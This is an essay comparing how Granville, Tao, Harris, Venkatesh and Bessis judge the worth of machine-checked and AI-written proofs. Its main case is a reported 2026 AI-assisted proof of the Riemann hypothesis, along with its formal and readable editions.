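On 25 November Luke Sernau of Anthropic, working with colleagues and Claude, posted a complete rewrite in two editions, a compact one of about 76,000 lines and a readable one of about 300,000, with documentation and a navigation guide. The original took 21 hours to compile on a powerful rented machine, while the new version takes an hour or two on a good desktop computer. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that six checkers accepted the compact edition the next day. Reading the compact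 edition at ten seconds a line would take about a month. Jay calculates that it would fill fewer than 1,300 pages at the original ratio of code to text, though the conversion is rough.

A shorter proof is not necessarily clearer. Granville had already considered programs that compress formal proofs and saw no obvious reason why the shortest version should be the best. The rewrite supports his view, since the version meant for people is four times as long as the compact one.

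Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, has gone further towards an ordinary written account. Two days after the announcement he had a 265-page working guide to the proof for the original zeta function, written with the help of three AI systems. It derives the hypothesis from one main inequality and two estimates that it proves from published theorems. It reduces the main inequality to 13 hypotheses in classical language, none of which it proves outright. It also works through the simplest case in full, one of the ways Granville recommends to explain a proof.

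People's understanding of the proof met some of Granville's tests. Alpöge's note placed it among known ideas on the first day, and people could restate its plan within a few days. They could not yet restate the hard part, and there was little sign that anyone had adapted the method to a new problem. *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, in Plus Maths, describes how hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear Thorne, a number theorist, talk about the proof. The community was doing what Granville says it does, but it started after it knew that the theorem was true.

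That order lets readers of the Riemann proof put their effort into why it works, rather than asking at every difficult step, as they must with an ordinary preprint, whether the step is hard or just wrong. They will still have to work through the details themselves.

### Whether mathematicians agree on what explains

Granville's argument assumes that mathematicians can recognise a proof that gives understanding. Matthew Inglis and Andrew Aberdein tested a related assumption in *Diversity in proof appraisal* (2016) by asking mathematicians to assess the same proof for its aesthetics, intricacy, precision and usefulness. The mathematicians disagreed widely about all four. If experts differ this much, perhaps "understanding" is a matter of taste and gives no common standard for judging machines.

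But none of those four qualities is quite the same as explanation. Juan Pablo Mejía-Ramos, Inglis and two colleagues studied explanation directly in *Mathematicians' Assessments of the Explanatory Value of Proofs* (2021). In their study, 38 mathematicians compared several proofs of one proposition and judged which explained it better, and their agreement was extremely high. People may be better at comparing proofs than at scoring one in isolation. Proofs short enough for such an experiment are very different from the Riemann proof, so neither result settles how experts would judge it. Still, Granville needs only fairly coarse judgements here. Few number theorists are likely to prefer 17 million uncommented lines to a finished version of Rubinstein's guide.

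### Whether machines will explain

The assumption that a machine's proof will stay opaque is more open to doubt, and Granville never fully held it. In 2023 he thought it "evident" that a proof checker could also produce a readable proof, by learning what kinds of high-level argument people appreciate. He proposed a test in which judges would try to tell a machine's proof from a Fields medallist's.

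Early signs suggest that he was right. In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous claim about how hard it is to find approximate solutions to certain problems. On the social network Mathstodon, theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes a commentator who complained that most of the papers were hard to read, even for experts. But Claude supplied a better-written version of the Unique Games proof when someone asked for one, and the commentator wondered why OpenAI hadn't asked for this itself.

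But a machine's explanation can be wrong even when its formal proof is right. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen on the proof that OpenAI announced for the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow. They show that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written proof that accompanies it. The formal proof can still be correct, but a reader who studies the written one may be learning a different argument, possibly a faulty one. Lean cannot check the written explanation, so for now somebody has to read it and compare it with the code, which takes the kind of understanding Granville wants to preserve.

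Granville's forecasts about discovery have held up less well. In the same 2023 paper, he wrote that simulating creativity and intuition on a machine "seems very far away", and that nobody knew when, or whether, a proof assistant would generate its own proofs. Alpöge says Claude "far outpaced" him near the end and proposed the step he found most astonishing. But Granville's argument doesn't depend on these forecasts, because it concerns what people gain from a proof, regardless of who found it.

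### The Clay prize

The Riemann hypothesis is a Clay Millennium problem, so the prize rules that Granville cites now apply to a real case. The rules require a refereed publication before the two-year wait can begin. A four-page note on a personal website and a library of code do not meet that requirement.

The further condition, general acceptance among mathematicians, may be easier to satisfy than Granville supposed, because it does not require understanding. Torres reports that Konstantin Kakaes of Quanta Magazine predicted on the day of the announcement that if the code passed its checks, mathematicians would probably accept the proof before anyone understood it. The journal is likely to be the greater obstacle, because its referees will want something they can read, which somebody will have to write.

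## How Tao, Harris and others compare with Granville

Long before Granville, the Fields medalist William Thurston argued that mathematicians should measure their progress by what people understand. Collas (2026) points out that Thurston starts his 1994 essay "On proof and progress in mathematics" by asking how mathematicians advance human understanding of mathematics, rather than the more obvious question of how they prove theorems.

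One of Thurston's examples was the four colour theorem. Appel and Haken's computer proof had caused a good deal of controversy, which he thought arose because people wanted to understand why four colours are enough and couldn't learn that from a huge computation. He thought doubts about the theorem or the proof had little to do with it.

Granville, by contrast, stresses that few specialists trusted the details until the simpler proof of 1996. Both motives seem to have been real. In *Knowledge Collapse*, a June 2026 essay for Boston Review, Harris quotes the British mathematician Frank Bonsall, for whom the essential element of a proof was "our own personal understanding". Bonsall said nobody could get that from an argument partly hidden in a box. The 1996 proof ended the doubts Granville describes, but it still needed a computer, so it can't have done much to answer Bonsall's objection, and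 a better machine check wouldn't have answered it either.

Four mathematicians have taken up the problem since AI made it urgent. Terence Tao of UCLA uses AI and proof assistants heavily in his own work. Michael Harris, a number theorist at Columbia University, writes the newsletter Silicon Reckoner and distrusts AI companies. Akshay Venkatesh of the Institute for Advanced Study is interested in how machines might change mathematical concepts, and David Bessis left academic mathematics to found a machine-learning company. All four care about understanding as much as Granville does, but they disagree with him and with one another about how much a machine check is worth and what mathematicians stand to lose.

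### What a proof is for

In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, an essay based on a public lecture, Tao (2026) starts with the simplest goal he can think of, which is to solve as many open problems as possible. That produces many wrong solutions, so he adds that somebody must verify each one. But a proof can be verified without anyone understanding it, so he adds that the authors must explain it. Then other mathematicians have to digest the result and use it. Finally, someone has to work it into the standard theory of the field, with "its right proof rather than its first proof". Tao considers this last stage the slowest and the most valuable.

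Granville would probably agree with nearly all of this, but he puts the steps in a different order. He thinks the community finds out whether a proof is right by understanding and using it. In Tao's scheme, a machine can settle that early on, and people do most of the understanding afterwards. The Riemann proof followed Tao's order, as did another of Alpöge's results. Mohammed Abouzaid told Quanta Magazine that a formal proof of that other result was making people confident in the statement, while the effort to digest the argument had "just begun".

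In *The fall of the theorem economy* (2026), Bessis says that one of his own best theorems took only a few pages to prove once he had the right definitions. The hard part was to suspect that something like it should hold, and to invent a language for stating it. But his reputation came from solving a classical conjecture with the help of one of those definitions. He argues that rewarding only theorems worked until recently because people could hardly ever prove a difficult one without inventing good concepts on the way. Once machines can, a theorem is a poor measure of what its author has contributed. Granville comes close to this when he asks whether people can adapt a proof to new problems, but his community standard tests proofs, so it is of little use to someone whose best work is a definition.

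Venkatesh doubts that proof is "the central activity" of mathematics. In Quanta Magazine's *Live from ICM 2026* (2026), a conversation recorded at the International Congress of Mathematicians in July, he compared mathematics to storytelling, with proofs as part of the grammar. He also said that it makes little sense to ask whether machines can do what mathematicians value now, because using machines will change what they value. So the value of a proof depends on how mathematicians see it, and they may soon see it differently. This is awkward for Granville because his standard of proof rests on their judgement. He knows that standards of proof have changed before, but if mathematicians stopped caring whether they could restate a proof in their own words, his standard would give him no grounds to object.

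Harris gives the most personal answer, writing in Boston Review that mathematicians do mathematics because they like finding out the reasons for things. He quotes Yuri Manin's remark that a good proof is one that "makes us wiser". He also admits that the philosophers who have recently tried to define mathematical understanding all disagree. Granville's definition is easier to use, since one can at least test whether somebody can restate or adapt a proof.

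### What a machine check adds

Tao has a reason for wanting formal proofs that hardly applied when Granville wrote *Accepted proofs* in 2023. Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI*, explain that experienced mathematicians judge a proof partly by its "smell", before checking the steps. A clear strategy is one good sign, because it makes people more likely to be able to repair a local error, which is what Granville calls robustness. But AI models learn to produce text that looks like a correct proof, and this text can read perfectly and still contain a blunder such as the claim that all odd numbers are prime.

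Referees also rely on what they know about the author, as Granville has done. Andrew Blumberg works on First Proof, a project that tests AI systems on research problems whose solutions nobody has posted online. He told Harris that people have reputations to protect, while a machine can turn out wrong proofs endlessly. A proof assistant checks the logic regardless of style or reputation. The informal checks Granville trusts are therefore weakest for AI-written proofs, which is also where his remark that Lean may be no more secure than human work is least plausible.

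Machine checks also let strangers work together. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math* (2026), Tao told an incredulous panel in 2014 that hundreds of mathematicians might one day work on a single project and have computers check the result. In *Explicit estimates, outstanding tasks v2*, a forum thread from January, Tao (2026) was running a similar project. One task was to prove that the least common multiple of $1, 2, \dots, n$ is not "highly abundant" when $n$ is large. A number is highly abundant if its divisors add up to more than those of any smaller number, so it is enough to find a smaller number $M$ whose divisors add up to at least as much. Tao had split the proof into numbered lemmas, including a lower bound for $\sigma(M)/M$, where $\sigma(M)$ is the sum of the divisors of $M$. A volunteer can prove that bound from the definition of $M$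 without knowing why $M$ was chosen, and Lean checks that the pieces fit together. The volunteers had nearly finished after little more than a day.

In March 2026 Tao and Klowden wrote that formalising a proof typically took five to ten times as long as writing it. On 21 June, according to *When Terence Tao Says AI Crossed the Critical Threshold of Math Formalization* (2026), Tao posted that AI was completing almost every formalisation task in one of his number theory projects within hours. Shortly before, volunteers had needed weeks for the same tasks. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports that Hugo Duminil-Copin, another Fields medallist, considered AI useful mainly for writing and transcription in December 2025, but said by August that the best models surpassed him on some tasks. Like Granville in 2025, both revised their view of what machines can do, though in his August essay Tao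 still requires a person who can explain the proof.

He and Klowden also point out errors that Lean cannot catch. Fermat's Last Theorem says that $a^n+b^n=c^n$ has no solution in natural numbers when $n$ is greater than 2. An AI model that counts zero as a natural number could "disprove" it with $0^3+1^3=1^3$, and Lean would accept the proof.

Harris grants that proof assistants reject an AI model's false deductions, but says they "do not make us wiser". He had already questioned certainty as a goal in *Why not rather untruth?*, a 2024 Silicon Reckoner post. Vladimir Voevodsky hoped that formal checking would replace the "complex system of mutual trust based on reputations" that mathematics relies on. Harris asks, without answering, whether the real value of mathematics might lie in the possibility of establishing such trust, in which case making it unnecessary would be a loss.

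But the same post also gives a good reason to want computer verification: the dispute over Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture, an important statement about whole numbers with $a+b=c$ and their prime factors. Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix raised objections to the proof. A large group of mathematicians rejects the proof, and a small group rejects the objections. Neither trust nor Granville's community standard has produced agreement, but a formal proof probably would, if anyone could write one.

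Venkatesh is more interested in how little a correct chain of steps can convey. Venkatesh, in *Human mathematics in the age of reasoning machines* (2025), gives the example of a single formula that defines a group, the structure mathematicians use to describe symmetry:

$$x\cdot\bigl(y\cdot(((z\cdot z^{-1})\cdot(u\cdot y)^{-1})\cdot x)\bigr)^{-1}=u.$$

Every group satisfies the formula. The factor $z\cdot z^{-1}$ drops out, $(u\cdot y)^{-1}$ equals $y^{-1}\cdot u^{-1}$, and after more cancelling only $u$ is left. A program called OTTER proved the converse, that anything satisfying the formula is a group, in about thirty lines. Venkatesh challenges his readers to work out how even the first few lines follow from one another. Breaking the jumps into smaller steps makes the proof unmanageably long. Granville hoped for proofs whose steps readers could expand, but a reader could expand every step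 of this one and still not find a plan.

### What is at risk

Tao worries mainly that machines will produce proofs faster than people can digest them. Torres reports that OpenAI's October release contained 377 results, most of them from a single prompt. Tao also worries about explanations that are too smooth. A person's proof usually shows where the author struggled, perhaps in an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, so readers know where to slow down. He reproduces a page from a 1991 paper by Jean Bourgain that he covered with frustrated notes when he was young. He learned how Bourgain thought by struggling through such papers. This complicates Granville's preference for a clear one-page proof, because a page can be clear without showing which step was hard.

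Harris thinks the important question is whose interests the machines serve. He doubts that AI companies care about the Riemann hypothesis because of encryption, since numerical evidence for the hypothesis was already as good as a proof "for all commercial purposes". He thinks they want a trophy that attracts attention and then investment. Handshake AI offered members of his department $185 to $400 an hour to help train a model, with the results going to whichever company had commissioned the work. Harris says mathematics only works as a gift economy in which people share their reasons freely.

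The Riemann proof gives him some support. Torres reports that Alpöge called the timing of his announcement "subject to a constraint to respect", which he had discussed with Anthropic's leadership. But Alpöge released the code, and a readable edition soon followed. A company's motives do not make a proof less true or harder to learn from. They matter more when the company keeps its methods secret. Tao sees this danger too. According to eChai's *The Navier-Stokes Week AI* (2026), on 3 September, five days before OpenAI announced its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, Tao posted a scenario in which a company solves the problem in secret and adds almost nothing to mathematics.

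Bessis fears that machines will take away the reward for explaining things. Early in 2026 the startup Math Inc produced a Lean version of Maryna Viazovska's results on packing spheres in 8 and 24 dimensions. Its 200,000 lines contained nothing that later work could easily build on. Volunteers who had been working on a cleaner version for years would no longer get credit for being first. Patrick Massot warned that companies would turn the field into a "giant radioactive wasteland". Bessis had once done something similar on a small scale when he announced what he considers his best theorem in a remark on a slide and never wrote it up, which left nobody else a reason to write it up either.

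He says unintelligible proofs are not "accretive", meaning that they give mathematics nothing to build on. In April he rated AI models' ability to turn such proofs into usable theory at barely above zero. The November rewrite of the Riemann proof suggests that the models have improved, although shorter code with a guide is still some way from a general theory. People also rushed to explain that proof even though nobody had promised them credit for being first. But the proof settled the most famous problem in mathematics, and most of OpenAI's 377 results will not attract as much attention.

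Venkatesh is concerned that machines could change the concepts themselves. He compares how he and AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind program, approached a competition problem. The problem asks for all positive whole numbers $a$ and $b$ such that the greatest common divisor of $a^n+b$ and $b^n+a$ is the same for every large $n$. Venkatesh's reflex was to look at remainders after division by a prime, because much of school algebra still works with those remainders. AlphaProof used remainders after division by $ab+1$ from the start.

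A proof from there is short. Neither $a$ nor $b$ shares a factor with $ab+1$, so for some $k$ both $a^k$ and $b^k$ leave remainder 1 when divided by $ab+1$. If $n$ is one less than a multiple of $k$, then $a\cdot a^n$ leaves remainder 1. So does $a\cdot(-b)$, which means $a^n$ and $-b$ leave the same remainder. Therefore $ab+1$ divides $a^n+b$ and, by symmetry, $b^n+a$. The greatest common divisor of these two numbers is the same for all large $n$, so $ab+1$ divides it for all large $n$. If $n$ is a large multiple of $k$, then $a^n+b$ leaves the same remainder as $1+b$, so $ab+1$ divides $b+1$, which forces $a=1$. By symmetry, $b=1$.

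A reader can follow and restate all this without knowing how anyone would think of $ab+1$. Venkatesh writes "Who knows why?" about the guess. Working with primes suits people because it reuses what they learned at school, which a machine doesn't have to do. He thinks that as machines take over routine work, mathematicians may drop concepts that existed to make that work bearable, until mathematicians of today and of the near future can barely understand each other. Granville's tests depend on mathematicians sharing a body of known ideas in which to place a proof, and on Venkatesh's account those ideas could change within a generation.

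### What should be done

Tao proposes a stricter rule than any in Granville. He says that authors who cannot give "a clear, expert-level talk" on a result should not publish it, and that a proof nobody can explain is "incomplete, even if it has been formally verified". The Riemann proof was incomplete by that rule on 20 November, and Torres reports that Tao placed it at the far end of a range from readable proofs to proofs that exist only in Lean. "Incomplete" seems a better word than "unproved", because it means that there is work left to do without denying that the theorem is proved.

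He also wants mathematicians to give less credit for being first and more for refereeing and explaining. He has done some of this work himself. The feed aggregator TagTeam lists two of his blog posts from summer 2026 on new counterexamples. He called one of the posts only "a partial digestion".

Tao and Harris both support the Leiden Declaration, a set of 23 recommendations on AI and mathematics from June 2026, but they emphasize different parts. Tao mainly quotes its advice to individual mathematicians, such as disclosing their tools and crediting their sources. Harris, who attended the workshop behind it, stresses its warning that the industry threatens the autonomy of mathematics and its statement that mathematicians may choose whether to use AI. He prefers small projects that need no commercial product.

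Venkatesh hopes that AI will push mathematicians to treat their subject more as one of the humanities. Bessis wanted them to tell the public what they really produce before it was too late. In April he imagined an AI company proving the Riemann hypothesis within a year in 2,000,000 lines of Lean. Mathematicians who complained that nobody could read the proof would look like sore losers. He didn't expect this exact scenario. It took seven months, and the proof was more than eight times as long as the one he had imagined.

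| | What a proof is for | What a machine check adds | Main risk | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granville | Persuading people and helping them understand | Strong evidence, little insight | Proofs that nobody can repair or reuse | Explain and check in many ways |
| Tao | A first step towards settled theory | Protection from plausible errors; larger teams | Proofs pile up undigested | Give more credit for explaining |
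| Harris | Making people wiser | Correctness only | Companies set the goals | Defend mathematicians' autonomy |
| Venkatesh | Part of a story for other people | Steps that may convey little | Concepts change beyond recognition | Value the human side of the subject |
| Bessis | Evidence of good concepts | Correctness, with little to build on | Nobody gains by explaining | Stop counting theorems |

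### Whether Tao's division of labour would satisfy Granville

Tao expects machines to take over more of the proving and checking, while people concentrate on motives, explanations and theory. Granville's own account of refereeing suggests that this could give him what he wants. Experts already divide the checking among themselves, and they are weakest on steps that look standard, such as Goldston and Yildirim's false lemma. Machines can check those steps, which leaves people more time to understand the rest.

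Machine proofs can also lead to human ones. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University gave an example at the July congress. An OpenAI model had refuted a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs among $n$ points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A week later, people used ideas from that proof to settle a different question, the sum-product problem. Adapting a proof to a new problem is the hardest of Granville's tests of understanding.

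The case against Tao's plan is that people may not be able to explain what they have not worked through. There is some historical evidence for Granville's view that understanding comes from doing the detailed work. Venkatesh cites Stephanie Dick's research on mathematicians who handed their scratch work to AURA, an early theorem-proving program. They gained insight into how the program behaved instead of into the problem. Kontorovich gives the example of Gauss, who made long tables by hand and might otherwise never have noticed how the density of the primes is related to the logarithm. (Kontorovich would accept that loss for the sake of the technology.)

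Splitting a proof into small tasks makes this worse. A volunteer who proves a bound on $\sigma(M)/M$ sees only part of the plan but at least learns some number theory, which doesn't happen when AI does the task in an hour. The organiser still knows how the parts fit together, but today's organisers learned their craft by working through the kind of steps that machines are now taking over.

Tao recognises the problem and wants tight limits on AI in the training of young mathematicians. Those limits may protect their exercises, but they don't give a doctoral student much reason to spend a month on a lemma that a machine can prove in a morning. For mathematicians who are already experienced, Tao's plan is probably better than the refereeing Granville describes. Those starting now would have to gain that experience another way, perhaps by taking machine proofs apart and rebuilding them, as Rubinstein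 has been doing with the Riemann proof. It is too early to know whether that works as well.
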